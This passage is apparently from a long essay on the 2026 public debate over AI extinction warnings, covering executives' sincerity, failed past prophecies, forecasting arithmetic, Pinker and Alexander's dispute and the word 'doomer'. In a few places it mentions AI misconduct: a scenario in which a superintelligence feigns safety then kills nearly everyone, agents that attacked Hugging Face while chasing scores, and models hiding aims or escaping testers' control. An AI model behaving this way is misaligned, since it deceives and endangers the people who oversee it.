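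This is strong evidence that Amodei believed the warning in 2013. If he had been pretending, he would have spent an evening arguing about a subject most people found ridiculous, all to help a company he would not found for years. Goedecke makes the same point about the wider group, whose members have explained their fears in writing for about two decades. He concludes that they have "earned the right to be treated as sincere". He has no stake in agreeing with them, since he finds the idea of extinction by AI too silly to believe.

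However, someone who was sincere early on may still be acting from self-interest now. They can believe a warning and still repeat it when doing so is most profitable. The coalition Hedley proposed could be an honest attempt to prevent a race, but it would still look like a cartel to Andreessen. Opinions can also change over thirteen years, especially when a person's fortune comes to depend on an AI company's success.

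Altman's record is harder to interpret than Amodei's. In 2015 he called superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. In 2024, when OpenAI was raising record sums, his essay *The Intelligence Age* discussed disruption to jobs but did not mention extinction. In 2026 he was warning again. If he were using fear to attract investors, he would probably not have dropped it when he needed them most. But the changes in tone also fit someone who says whatever suits his company at the time, and the public record does not settle whether he is sincere.

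The old documents support only part of what the executives now say. They show that Amodei feared superintelligence long before he could profit from it. They don't show that he already believed people could build it safely and that a company like his should be among the builders. That belief allows Anthropic to carry on, so if money has influenced his judgment, it more likely influenced this belief than his fear. Someone who distrusts Amodei because of his shares should be more suspicious of his reassurances than of his warnings.

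### Whether the plot would be foolish

Finally, Alexander argues that if the companies were plotting in these ways, the plots would be "incredibly dumb". This is logically his weakest point, since companies do make stupid plans, but the events of 2025 and 2026 give it some support.

Anthropic's warnings have worked badly as a way to obtain mild rules that hurt only its competitors. A company that wants to write the rules for its industry needs friends in government, and the warnings helped to make Anthropic enemies there. Sacks attacked the company, Trump called the danger a hoax, and Moreno publicly told Amodei to change his tone. The warnings have also produced demands that Anthropic could not want, including Zeteo's call to nationalise the AI companies and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus's proposal, which Newport welcomed, to boycott Anthropic's and OpenAI's products. A national poll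 that Zvi cites found that nearly eight in ten Americans favoured slowing or stopping AI development.

The warning may have helped Anthropic raise money, or at least done no harm. In early October, three weeks after Amodei called for a slowdown, investors were discussing valuing the company at nearly $2 trillion, about 42 times its revenue, according to Moreno's letter. The Business Times' *The end might be nigh. Here, have some Anthropic shares* (2026) reports that the shares rose 17% above the offer price when trading began on November 19. So investors were still willing to buy after the company's chief executive had asked for limits on its growth. This counts against the idea that a warning hurts a company so much that only a sincere person would give it.

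The 17% rise doesn't show that the warnings made the shares more valuable. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI had publicly traded shares when Amodei published his September essay, so there was no share price to move that day. Investors may have ignored the call because Trump rejected it almost immediately and they expected no new law. They may also have liked it if they thought a slower race would cost less, or they may simply have been impressed by Anthropic's sales. The rise was not unusual either. Since 1980, new American shares have gained an average of nearly a fifth on their first day of trading, according to figures kept by the finance professor Jay Ritter.

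Nor can the share price show whether investors think AI will kill everyone. The Business Times calls buying the shares "both perverse and sensible", because buyers will profit if the fears are overblown, and if the fears are right nothing will matter anyway. The arithmetic supports this. Let p be the chance of extinction, and suppose that if humanity survives, a share will return R₁ and a government bond R₂. If extinction makes both worthless, the share is the better investment when

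(1 − p) × R₁ > (1 − p) × R₂

The term 1 − p is the same on both sides, so it cancels out. An investor who puts the chance of extinction at 50% would therefore make the same choice between the two as one who puts it at zero.

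## The charge of false prophecy

A sincere warning can still be wrong. When Jensen Huang said of the doomers that "their track record is literally horrible", he was relying on an old argument about prophecy. People have often predicted that technology would ruin civilisation, and civilisation is still here. Those who make this argument think predictions about superintelligence are no better founded and will probably fail too.

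Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026) lists nuclear war, pollution, exhausted resources, overpopulation and global warming as earlier versions of the same fear. It finds nothing similar in popular opinion during the Industrial Revolution, and says the later worry that coal would run out hardly spread beyond intellectuals. It accepts that each prediction has its own reasoning, which people should judge separately, but argues that so many similar predictions must have some common cause.

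The list mixes failed predictions with dangers that remain. Nuclear war is still possible, and eighty years without one don't show that the people who feared it were wrong. Other predictions failed outright, such as the ecologist Guy McPherson's claim that "there will be no humans on Earth by 2026". The writer Andrew Doyle thinks forecasts like McPherson's make it easy to dismiss warnings about AI as more of the same.

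### Famine, the year 2000 and GPT-2

The biologist Paul Ehrlich is the critics' favourite example. In *The Population Bomb* (1968) he predicted that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s, whatever anyone did. Famines in that decade, including those in Bangladesh and Cambodia, killed millions, but not hundreds of millions. Farmers in Asia and Latin America planted new kinds of wheat and rice that yielded far more, and the world's population has more than doubled since 1968.

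Ehrlich also lost a famous bet. In 1980 the economist Julian Simon offered to bet him that raw materials would get cheaper. Ehrlich and two colleagues chose copper, chromium, nickel, tin and tungsten, and took a notional $200 worth of each. If the total price after inflation was higher in 1990, Simon would pay them the difference, and if lower, they would pay him. The world's population grew by more than 800 million over the decade, but all five prices fell, and Ehrlich posted Simon a cheque for $576.07.

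The bet had clear terms and a date, which most prophecies lack. But Simon was also lucky. The economists Kiel, Matheson and Golembiewski later reran the bet for every ten-year period from 1900 to 2008 and found that Ehrlich would have won about 61% of the time.

The year-2000 bug is harder to judge. Many old programs stored only the last two digits of the year, so they might have read 2000 as 1900. Some people predicted power cuts, bank failures and worse. Companies and governments spent years and, by common estimates, roughly $300 billion worldwide repairing their software, and very little went wrong. The predicted power cuts did not happen, though a hospital computer in Sheffield miscalculated the risk of Down's syndrome for more than 150 pregnant women.

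When the year 2000 began with few computer failures, some people concluded that the alarm had been false, and others that the repairs had worked. Sceptics point out that Italy and South Korea spent much less and had few problems. Defenders answer that such countries had fewer old systems and benefited from software that others had already repaired. Successful prevention and a false alarm look much the same afterwards, so the small number of failures doesn't show which it was.

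In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could continue almost any text, but released only a small version. It said people might use the full model to write fake news, impersonate others or produce spam. It called the decision an experiment and said it wasn't sure the decision was right. News outlets described the model in headlines as too dangerous to release. OpenAI published larger versions in stages and the full model in November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

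Critics can fairly say that OpenAI overestimated GPT-2. But the company had warned of possible misuse, not extinction, and people have since used better models for every misuse it listed. The warning came early, and because OpenAI acted on it, researchers went without the full model for nine months.

The failed prediction most relevant to superintelligence may be one of Eliezer Yudkowsky's. In the early 2000s his institute guessed that its own AI would surpass humans between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010, but it never built such an AI. The forecast was hopeful, made when he was trying to bring superintelligence about, so it counts against his sense of timing more than against his later fears.

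### What a record can prove

Suppose one forecaster gives a 10% chance of catastrophe within a decade, another gives 1%, and an onlooker thinks they are equally likely to be right. If the decade passes without a catastrophe, the onlooker learns almost nothing about which forecaster was right, because the first had given that outcome a 90% chance and the second 99%. The odds between them move from even to 0.90 against 0.99, or about 48:52.

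Suppose the same two people had given the same figures for ten separate dangers that have nothing to do with each other, and all ten failed to appear. The odds are then 0.90^10 against 0.99^10, or 28:72. The onlooker should now prefer the second forecaster, but not by enough to ignore the first. A more confident prophet loses credibility much faster, as these odds against the 1% forecaster show:

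| First forecaster's figure | After one quiet decade | After ten independent cases |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 48:52 | 28:72 |
| 50% | 34:66 | about 1:930 |
| 99% | 1:99 | practically nil |

Ehrlich and McPherson were close to certain, so their failed predictions count heavily against them. Hubinger puts the chance of extinction within a decade at "more than 10%", so he would expect most decades like this one to pass without it, and one that did would count less against him. Yudkowsky and Soares predict only what happens if somebody builds superintelligence, so a decade in which nobody does doesn't test their prediction.

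Nobody would survive to record a correct forecast of extinction, so anyone who looks back over such forecasts will find only failures, however good the forecasters were. This doesn't excuse failed predictions of smaller disasters. If hundreds of millions of people had starved in the 1970s, as Ehrlich predicted, billions of survivors could have confirmed that he was right.

Critics also tend to leave out the warnings that came true. Virologists had predicted a pandemic for years before Covid-19. Before Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans in 2005, engineers had warned that a strong hurricane could flood the city.

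Some recent forecasts about AI can be tested soon. Wennerberg (2026), in *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?*, reports that the safety researcher Buck Shlegeris put the chance at "maybe 20%" that within a year misaligned AI will prevent people from going about life normally, whether because they are dead or enslaved or because of the wars and other damage it causes. Suppose a reader starts with even odds between Shlegeris and a sceptic who said 1%. A year in which nothing like this happened would move those odds only to 45:55. If both repeated their forecasts every year and nothing happened for ten years, the odds would be 11:89.

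### Pinker's objections

The best-known recent attack on the forecasts is the psychologist Steven Pinker's *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* (Pinker, 2026). Alexander, tired of Pinker's posts on the subject, had challenged him to a public debate in September. Pinker declined, calling such debates a spectator sport. He wrote that bets should be "over verifiable predictions, not audience persuasion", and called most of the doomers' scenarios "preposterous". His first example was the paperclip maximiser, an imaginary AI that consumes human bodies as raw material because its only aim is to make more paperclips.

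One of his objections is that the scenarios treat intelligence as a single quantity that rises from animals to people to machines and ends in omniscience. He thinks any intelligent system is a mechanism that solves some problems well and others badly, and that it can learn about the world only by observing and experimenting.

Alexander replied that GPT-6 is plainly more intelligent than GPT-3, whatever one thinks of the word "intelligent". In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, he cites research in which a single factor explains about 80% of the variation in AI systems' scores on tests as different as grammar and software engineering. He also recalls a joke paper arguing that machines can never be larger than humans, because "large" could mean tall, wide or heavy. A cruise ship is larger than a person in every way that matters, and Alexander expects that a later model will similarly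 be more intelligent than a person.

This answers the claim that general intelligence is too vague an idea to use, but not the point about experiments. A superintelligence that wanted a new drug or weapon would probably still have to test it, which could slow it down. The writer Richard Hanania, who discussed alignment with Pinker by email, similarly thinks that extra intelligence brings diminishing returns. But an AI could be dangerous without being omniscient.

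Alexander also turned the argument from past failures against Pinker. In 2022 they had disagreed about whether larger models would stop making mistakes in simple arithmetic, and Alexander was right. In 2023 Pinker mentioned another mistake by a model and doubted that the models would improve exponentially. The Chinese site IT之家 reports in *哈佛大学心理学家：渲染“AI 末日”无助于应对风险，应审慎开展安全工程* that Pinker has since admitted he underestimated what language models could do and didn't expect companies to launch products so recklessly. If Ehrlich's failures count against people who predict disaster, Pinker's mistakes should count against people who predict that AI will soon stop improving.

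But Pinker can be wrong about how fast AI improves and still be right that the danger is small. He argues that the paperclip story confuses intelligence with a desire to dominate. Critics usually reply that an AI could seek power as a means to almost any aim. According to Robbins (2026), in *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl*, Pinker also points out that AI depends on chips and electricity that people supply, while Alexander expects people to hand over control of these supplies themselves. Much of their disagreement is therefore about how people will behave. Pinker's reassurance depends on people keeping that control even when letting AI manage the supplies would be cheaper.

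In November Pinker returned to the subject in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (2026). He opened with *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 that Alexander helped to write. In one of its two endings a superintelligence waits until people think it is safe, then kills nearly everyone with biological weapons in mid-2030. Pinker noted that 2027, its authors' "modal (most likely) year" for superintelligence, was about six weeks away.

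He adds that their medians were later, which matters for scoring the forecast. Suppose someone gives 2027 a 15% chance, 2028 a 12% chance and every later year less. Then 2027 is the most likely single year, but there is an 85% chance that it will be some other year or never. An uneventful 2027 would count only slightly against such a forecast. Still, the authors put one year in the title, so readers could reasonably take it as the prediction.

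Pinker also objects to putting numbers on the risk. Alexander has put the chance that AI wipes out humanity at one in five to one in three, which Pinker says is higher than Marco Rubio's chance of winning the 2028 Republican nomination. Pinker dismisses such estimates as "moods with decimal points", a phrase Robbins quotes. Alexander was unsure how to respond, and wrote in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 462* that he didn't feel they had made progress, though he allowed that this might be his bias.

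### Whether anything could prove the warnings wrong

Matthew Barnett, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu founded Mechanize, a start-up that wants to automate all work, so they have an interest in the dispute. They complain in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (2025) that AI safety has "no standard argument to respond to", and they concentrate on the book by Yudkowsky and Soares, which predicts that training will give a superintelligence strange aims that nobody chose. Barnett and his colleagues see little sign of this in present models, which mostly behave as their developers trained them to. If the book's defenders answer that the behaviour of present models is not evidence about superintelligence, no evidence available before the disaster could prove them wrong.

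One reader answered that it is a mistake to accept only empirical evidence. That is partly right, since people can reason about things that haven't happened. The book's prediction is also falsifiable, strictly speaking. It would be false if a superintelligence ran for ten years and people were still alive, but that test would come too late to be useful.

Probability theory gives a fairer way to press the complaint. A person's present estimate has to equal the average of the estimates they would hold after each possible result of a test, weighted by how likely each result is. Suppose someone puts the risk at 10% and sees a 40% chance that a new model will try to escape its testers' control. If an escape attempt would raise their estimate to 15%, a clean result has to lower it to about 6.7%, because

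0.4 × 15% + 0.6 × 6.7% ≈ 10%

Someone who becomes more worried when models misbehave must become less worried when models behave well, so they cannot treat every result as a reason for alarm. They can say that good behaviour is weak evidence, for instance because a clever model might be pretending. But then they must have expected good behaviour, so bad behaviour should surprise them more and increase their worry more.

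People who warn about AI make some predictions that can be checked before a disaster. One is that models will pursue a high score in ways their developers never wanted, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face in 2026 did roughly this. Futrelle (2026) concludes from that summer's incidents that *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers*. The incidents are evidence against the view that agents would stay within their limits, but they are much weaker evidence about whether AI will kill everyone. Risk advocates would be more persuasive if they said in advance which results would lower their estimates of that risk.

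### What the probabilities are worth

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who also wrote *AI as Normal Technology*, think governments should not rely on estimates of extinction at all. In 2026 they republished a 2024 essay as *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*. They object to forecasts of extinction by AI in particular, and they don't accuse forecasters of wanting to mislead anyone. Narayanan advises an expert panel run by the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies forecasting.

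Narayanan and Kapoor explain that a probability can come from past cases, from a tested theory or from somebody's judgment. A car insurer counts accidents, and an astronomer calculates an asteroid's path from the laws of motion. AI has never wiped out a species like ours, and nobody has a tested theory of how it would do so, which leaves only judgment. They compare an estimate made this way to an announcement that there is an 80% chance aliens will land within ten years, which nobody would accept without asking for the evidence.

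Careful forecasters also disagree widely. The Irish Times' *If AI has a '10% chance' of killing us all by 2030* (2026) reports that in 2023 nine expert forecasters put the chance of an AI catastrophe that kills most of humanity by 2200 at 30.5%. In another study, 89 "superforecasters" (people with unusually good records of prediction) put the chance of extinction by AI this century at 0.38%. The questions differ, so the true disagreement is less than eightyfold. The philosopher Carissa Véliz thinks the superforecasters are probably closer to the truth, but that the wide spread mainly shows that "we are clueless".

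Philip Tetlock, the psychologist who made superforecasters famous, taught people to define a forecast precisely, set a deadline and wait. Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, points out that waiting is "not wholly satisfactory" when the forecast is the death of all humans. Tetlock is now part of a project in which AI systems also forecast smaller disasters, starting at the loss of a billion pounds or a thousand lives, which people would survive to check the forecasts. The systems put the chance of AI killing roughly a billion people at under 0.5% by 2030 and under 5% by 2050. A good record on smaller disasters would make these figures more credible, though extinction might have different causes.

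In an earlier essay on doomsday, Pinker gave a more general reason for doubt. He argued that nobody can check whether a rare event's probability was 1% or 0.01%, because that would require replaying history thousands of times and counting how often the event happens.

The usual reply is that governments cannot avoid making a judgment. If a government lets companies build superintelligence because it distrusts every estimate, it acts as if the risk were low, and it has no validated model to support that assumption either. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that the state owes people an explanation before it limits their freedom, especially when the policy is burdensome. This is a good reason to reject a ban based only on a probability estimate, but a weaker objection to rules that advocates can defend with test results, incidents and an explanation of how a system might escape control.

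### Acting on a warning that is probably wrong

Whether a rough estimate is good enough depends on what one means to do with it. Suppose a fruit grower hears that there is a 10% chance of frost tonight. Frost would destroy $20,000 worth of fruit, and heating the orchard, which would save all of it, costs $1,000. The cost-loss rule is to act when

probability × avoidable loss > cost

and here 0.10 × $20,000 = $2,000, so the grower should heat the orchard. On nine such nights out of ten there will be no frost. Over ten nights the grower will spend $10,000 on average to save $20,000, mostly responding to alarms that turn out to be false. A sound precaution usually follows a false alarm when the danger is unlikely but serious.

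The rule distinguishes the old cases better than their outcomes do. Holding back GPT-2 did little harm, so even a small chance of serious misuse could justify it. Repairing software before 2000 was expensive, but so was the possible damage. Ehrlich supported compulsory limits on births if voluntary ones failed, and withholding food aid from countries he considered beyond help. These much harsher measures could have done terrible harm. To justify them, he would have needed to be very sure both that the famines were coming and that his measures would prevent something worse.

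For AI, suppose a safety measure would remove a tenth of the risk of extinction, and value each of 8 billion lives at $1 million, a low figure by the standards of rich countries. On the superforecasters' estimate of 0.38%, the measure is worth up to

0.1 × 0.0038 × 8 billion × $1 million ≈ $3 trillion

If the risk is 10%, removing a tenth of it is worth about $80 trillion. A testing programme that did so for a few billion dollars would be worth the cost on either estimate, so the two sides could agree on it without agreeing on the probability. But a long worldwide moratorium would delay the cures and other benefits that Bostrom counts on, so whether it is worthwhile may depend on which estimate is right.

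The calculation also shows why Narayanan and Kapoor worry. When the loss is this large, a probability of one in a million would still justify spending $800 million, and anyone can invent a danger with that probability. No government could afford to respond to all of them. So advocates need evidence that the risk is more than a bare possibility and that their measure would reduce it. The rule also leaves out any harm that false alarms do by making people stop listening.

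### Newport's denial

Cal Newport thinks the argument over probabilities starts from a false assumption. He writes in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm* that Anthropic and OpenAI "are not able to create superintelligent AI". He says that nobody knows how to build it or even whether it is possible, and that making language models larger won't be nearly enough. He calls the hope that AI will improve itself until it is superintelligent a "warmed-over version" of an idea that futurists have repeated since the 1960s.

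One of his readers replied by citing ARC-AGI-3, a test of unfamiliar puzzles that people can solve without instructions. The reader wrote that the best models scored below 2% early in 2026 and had completely solved it by September. But in results from the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, the score depended on the tools the model was given. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the same tools as every other model, and 99.9% with tools that OpenAI had designed to help it manage its memory. Either score is a very large improvement for one year, although another reader objected that such tests don't measure raw intelligence.

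Stronger evidence came in November. Zvi reported in *AI #196* that Claude and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had proved the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics. Anthropic then shortened the proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000 in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Mother Jones reported only that Alpöge claimed to have a proof.

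Newport can reply that mathematics suits AI unusually well. A computer can check at once whether a proof is correct, so a model can train on millions of problems. There is no such quick and certain check for a plan to run a company or deceive a government. Success in mathematics therefore doesn't show that language models will surpass people at everything.

But his denial is more confident than his reasons allow. If nobody knows whether superintelligence is possible, he can't know that it is a fairy tale. Engineers had no blueprint for a machine that could prove hard theorems, but the ability appeared when they trained larger models on more data and practice problems. Not knowing how to build something is therefore weaker evidence that it is far off when people can train it instead of designing every part. The age of the idea proves little either, since people dreamed of flying for centuries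 before anyone built an aeroplane.

### Forecasts that people can score

Forecasts of AI capability have dates and observable outcomes, so people can check them. In early 2026, the AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, graded its predictions for 2025. It found that progress on the measures it could quantify had been about 65% as fast as in the scenario. At that speed, developments that the scenario spreads over two years would take a little over three. The project was grading its own work, but the result is easier to believe because it was unflattering.

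Their dates have moved in both directions. Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author, had come to expect a later date, but wrote in November 2026 that the intelligence explosion, by which he means runaway recursive self-improvement, "will be happening in 2027 after all", as Mother Jones reports. Wennerberg reports that the project's joint forecast is now that an AI will match an AI company's employees at research sometime in 2027. Revising often is a good habit in a forecaster, but it makes it hard to say which forecast to grade, so the fair solution is to score every version.

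More cautious forecasters have made larger errors in the other direction. In the 2022 tournament that produced the superforecasters' 0.38% estimate, the Forecasting Research Institute also asked whether AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The superforecasters gave this a 2.3% chance and the experts 8.6%. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind did it in July 2025. In 2026 the institute said that the median expert on its newer panel also seemed to be substantially underestimating progress. If the superforecasters thought extinction unlikely partly because they expected slow progress, they now have a reason to raise their estimate, but otherwise their mistake has little bearing on it.

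METR's November report on Anthropic comes closest to testing the forecast about self-improvement. In *AI 2027*, AI doubles the pace of a leading company's research into better algorithms by about the end of 2026, and METR's rough estimate for Anthropic was also a doubling. The match is inexact because the scenario compares research with and without AI's help, while METR compared current test scores with past ones.

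The redactions make it hard to say more. One sceptic of the intelligence explosion wrote that the report "is missing too much". Even Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR and is very worried, asked for much more and better evidence. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic founder, agreed that AI was speeding up the company's research but said it was "hard to say exactly how much". METR has also acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies.

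OpenAI found a much smaller effect in its own data, though many of its employees were using AI worth tens of thousands of dollars a day. Critics of the intelligence explosion theory add that AI capability has grown alongside enormous increases in spending and computing power, and that those increases may not continue.

A twofold speedup would not by itself lead to an explosion. Suppose each generation of models makes research g times faster than the last, but the next improvement is h times harder to find. Each generation then takes h/g times as long as the one before. If g is 1.5 and h is 1.2, the ratio is 0.8. If the first generation takes 6 months, the next two take 4.8 and 3.8, and in theory an unlimited number of generations fits into 30 months. If the two values are reversed, the ratio is 1.25, and the next two generations take 7.5 and 9.4 months. Researchers can't tell which case applies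 from today's speed alone. They would need several measurements over time, and they would have to separate AI's contribution from that of extra money and chips.

### From capability to extinction

Even an excellent forecaster of capability may be wrong about extinction. For superintelligence to kill everyone within a certain time, somebody has to build it, its makers have to lose control of it, and the loss of control has to end in everyone's death. With invented figures, a worried person might multiply

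50% × 40% × 50% = 10%

and a sceptic

50% × 2% × 10% = 0.1%

If somebody builds superintelligence on schedule, the first figure becomes 100% for both of them, so the worried person's estimate rises to 20% and the sceptic's to 0.2%. Both should be more concerned, but because they gave superintelligence the same chance of arriving, its arrival gives an onlooker no reason to trust one more than the other.

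That Scott Alexander was right and Pinker wrong about simple arithmetic therefore supports Alexander's view of how models improve, but gives much less support to his view that they may kill us. Ball complains that in September people assumed of the technology's makers that "surely they know best". The makers probably do know best how soon the next model will arrive, and seeing how models behave in training also helps them with the question of control. But whether an uncontrolled AI could kill every human depends on biology, weapons, power supplies and how governments respond, and a person can train language models for years without learning much about any of these.

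Evidence about the later steps would do more to settle the dispute. Researchers can test whether models hide their aims, whether people can reliably shut them down, and how these results change as models become more capable. If control kept improving as fast as capability, the worried person should lower the 40%, even if every capability forecast came true. The sceptic could not still defend 2% if control kept failing despite serious efforts to fix it.

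## The word "doomer" and the comparison with a cult

Few of the people whose record Huang attacked would call themselves doomers. The word first referred to people who feared the end of oil, and it now covers at least four kinds of people in the dispute over AI. Some critics also call the doomers a cult. Neither label is an argument that the warnings are false, though how a group forms its beliefs can affect how much its opinion should count.

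### From oil to climate to AI

Peak oil is the point at which world oil production stops growing and starts to fall. In the 2000s people argued on internet forums about what would happen then, and "doomer" became the word for those who expected civilisation to collapse. Canada's Globe and Mail reported the word in March 2008, but it was in use by 2006. In Peak Oil Debunked's *Confessions of an Ex-Doomer*, published that year, a writer with the pen name Doctor Doom described reading a website that predicted billions of deaths and going into "a black despair". Doctor Doom soon found two kinds of doomer. Fatalists thought they could only wait for the end. "Powerdowners" planned to wind industrial society down to a world of small farms, and seemed to look forward to it. Both groups used "optimist" for anyone who doubted that collapse was inevitable.

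The religious comparison is just as old. Doctor Doom referred to "a doomsday cult", and Bull's *Meet The Doomers* (2009) cited a Toronto Star report about the "high priests of the doomer set".

The word then moved to the climate debate, where it came to mean mainly someone who had lost hope and did too little. In September 2018 users of the forum 4chan drew the Doomer as a cartoon of a man in his twenties who has stopped trying. A year later the novelist Jonathan Franzen argued in the New Yorker that people should stop pretending they could avert a climate catastrophe, and the quarrel over his essay brought the word to a wider public. The climate scientist Michael Mann, who wants rapid cuts in emissions, said such writers encourage inaction, just as people who deny climate change do.

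When people began to apply "doomer" widely to AI in 2022 and 2023, the complaint was nearly the reverse. Critics objected that AI's doomers wanted to do too much, such as pausing research or banning it. The shorthand p(doom) had probably first appeared in a 2009 online comment, and anyone who gave a high figure could now expect to be called a doomer.

### Four meanings

Someone who calls another person a doomer may mean that the person gives catastrophe a substantial probability, thinks it nearly certain, has given up, or wants stricter rules. These often come apart:

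| Meaning of "doomer" | Peak-oil fatalist | Yudkowsky | Amodei | Gary Marcus in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives catastrophe a substantial chance | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Thinks it nearly certain | Yes | Yes, if anyone builds superintelligence | No | No |
| Has given up | Yes | No | No | No |
| Wants stricter rules | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Yudkowsky comes closest to fatalism. In an essay posted on April Fool's Day 2022, he wrote that humanity was not going to solve alignment and should aim to "die with dignity". But he measured dignity by how much a person's work improved the odds of survival, and he told readers to keep working. He has since campaigned for a worldwide ban, which would be pointless if he had given up.

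In April 2023, Marcus asked whether he was a doomer. He doubted that robots would take over the world but feared that AI misinformation would undermine democracy. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who writes about panics over technology, answered in Techdirt's *The AI Doomers' Playbook* that he was not. She defines a doomer as someone who meets all seven of her conditions, which include making up scenarios in which AI wipes out humanity, having no evidence for them, having consumed too much science fiction, wanting to stop AI and asking for money.

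This definition at least excludes people like Marcus. But it counts people as doomers only if they are wrong, which is what their critics need to prove. Weiss-Blatt also doesn't keep to it. Her first example in the same article is Altman, who doesn't meet the condition about stopping AI because he was building it as fast as he could.

Andreessen used the word even more loosely in *Why AI Will Save the World*, which his firm, a16z, published in June 2023. He starts with "the first and original AI doomer risk", which is that AI kills everyone. A few paragraphs later he uses "this kind of doomer" for someone worried about hate speech and misinformation, and then he turns to the "automation-kills-jobs doomers". He also writes that AI safety experts and AI ethicists "are paid to be doomers". Yet many AI ethicists think the talk of extinction is nonsense, and one of the best known, the computer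 scientist Timnit Gebru, has attacked it for years.

A loose word like this makes a bad argument easy to miss:

1. Doomers think AI will certainly kill everyone, which is absurd.
2. This senator wants the government to test AI models, so she is a doomer.
3. So her proposal is absurd.

"Doomer" means "someone who thinks catastrophe is certain" in the first line and "someone who wants stricter rules" in the second. The senator may be worried about hackers rather than catastrophe. People who fear AI can make the same mistake in their own favour, by counting everyone who supports testing as someone who expects a catastrophe.

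### The word in politics

Andreessen went further in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* in October 2023. He wrote that society had suffered a "mass demoralization campaign" for sixty years, under names including existential risk, sustainability, tech ethics and risk management, as 404 Media reported. He also wrote that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives" (quoted in Fortune, 2023) and compared preventing life-saving AI to murder. If he is right, even a person who wants only a few months of extra testing is morally in the wrong, and it hardly matters whether that person's p(doom) is 1% or 99%.

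The next big fight was over SB 1047, a bill that the California state senator Scott Wiener introduced in 2024. It would have required developers who spent more than $100 million on training a model to have a safety plan and a way to shut the model down. It aimed to prevent harms such as mass deaths, or a cyberattack on infrastructure that did at least $500 million of damage. Some opponents dismissed it as the doomers' bill. They had some reason to, because one of its sponsors was the campaigning arm of the Center for AI Safety, the nonprofit that had organised the 2023 statement on extinction. But someone could support the bill without fearing extinction, since ordinary hackers might one day do $500 million of damage with a good enough model.

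Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 that September. He objected that it singled out the largest and most expensive models, whether or not anyone used them for something risky, and could give the public a false sense of security. Supporters could answer him by pointing to what large models can do, whereas the word "doomer" contains no claim about the bill for them to answer.

In September 2026 the Trump administration treated the warnings as the work of political enemies. On September 13, Trump blamed "negative forces" for "bringing up things that won't happen" (Hindustan Times, *Trump slams AI critics after Anthropic CEO, OpenAI chief raise alarm*). The next day he wrote, "There is a SICK conspiracy going on against AI and Data Centers", and added that only China was happy about it (AP, *Trump dismisses new AI guardrails, says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'*, 2026). He called himself the "Hoax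 Buster". Basu notes in *I am the Hoax Buster* (2026) that Trump put the fear of AI in the same category as the Russia investigation, climate change and his impeachments.

Basu reports that David Sacks has blamed the alarm on a well-funded "Doomer Industrial Complex" that includes former Biden officials, and that he and his podcast co-hosts suggested the reaction to Coxon's posts was a "psyop" tied to the coming elections and to competition from open-source AI. Hallas (2026) reports in *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players* that Sacks also suggested Coxon's resignation was "orchestrated".

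Organisations that warn about AI do have wealthy donors and coordinate campaigns. But some of the people who wanted more oversight worked for Trump, and they were not acting out of loyalty to Biden. Hindustan Times' *Inside the White House Tussle to Sway Trump on AI* reports that Trump's chief of staff, Susie Wiles, and his Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, were unhappy when Sacks persuaded him in May to scrap an order on government review of AI models. Bessent feared that cyberattacks using AI would damage the banks. He and Wiles later got Trump to sign a weaker order, and they and other officials kept meeting almost daily to discuss the risks.

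Sacks told CBS News that the fears are overblown but caution is still warranted, according to its report *Trump vows to form "AI Force"*. A few days later, he praised Trump for refusing the "pause" that Sacks said Senators Bernie Sanders and Elizabeth Warren were demanding, according to Financial Express' *From 'hoax' to 'AI Force'*. This doesn't answer Amodei, who had asked for pacing rather than a pause.

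### Whether to use the word

The main objection to "doomer" is that it turns a conclusion into an identity. This can make it harder to change one's mind, because a doomer who reads a good paper and lowers their estimate of the risk from 30% to 10% has also left a group, and may lose friends over it. Opponents also have less reason to listen to someone whose views they think they already know. The programmer Paul Graham argued in 2009 that people can't have a fruitful argument about anything that has become part of their identity, and advised them to make as few things as possible part of it.

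The word "doomer" is also open to more ordinary objections. Most of the people it describes did not choose it, it sounds like "boomer", and many who use it mean it as an insult.

Defenders of the word "doomer" reply that a movement that spends tens of millions of dollars a year on politics needs a name, and that nobody has found a better one. "AI safety" also covers people who work on reliability or bias and never think about extinction. "AI pessimist" would include Gebru. Some campaigners tried "AI notkilleveryoneism". a16z's essay called that term clear but not yet widely adopted, and it never caught on. Some people in Berkeley who share many of the worries say "doomer" without hostility.

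These are fair reasons to use "doomer" in conversation, where everybody knows who is meant. They are weaker reasons to use it in an argument, because "people who think AI will probably kill everyone" is just a few words longer and can't be taken to include people who only want audits.

"Accelerationist" has the same problem, although some of the people it describes chose it themselves. The effective accelerationists, an online movement that appeared in 2022, want to develop technology as fast as possible, and some of them don't mind if machines eventually replace humanity. *The All-In-ification of Trump's AI agenda* (Basu, 2026) also calls Trump's AI doctrine accelerationist. But Trump promised the public that "the robots will not be taking over", so he shares the movement's policy but not its most unpopular belief.

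The headline of Futrelle's article attacks "AI risk deniers", which echoes the term "climate change deniers". People who deny climate change reject measurements of something that has already happened, while extinction by AI is a forecast. The phrase also groups Trump, who calls the danger a hoax, with Cal Newport, who thinks superintelligence is a fairy tale but condemns the companies for releasing agents that can hack. Newport would probably agree with much of what Futrelle wants governments to do.

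### The comparison with a religion

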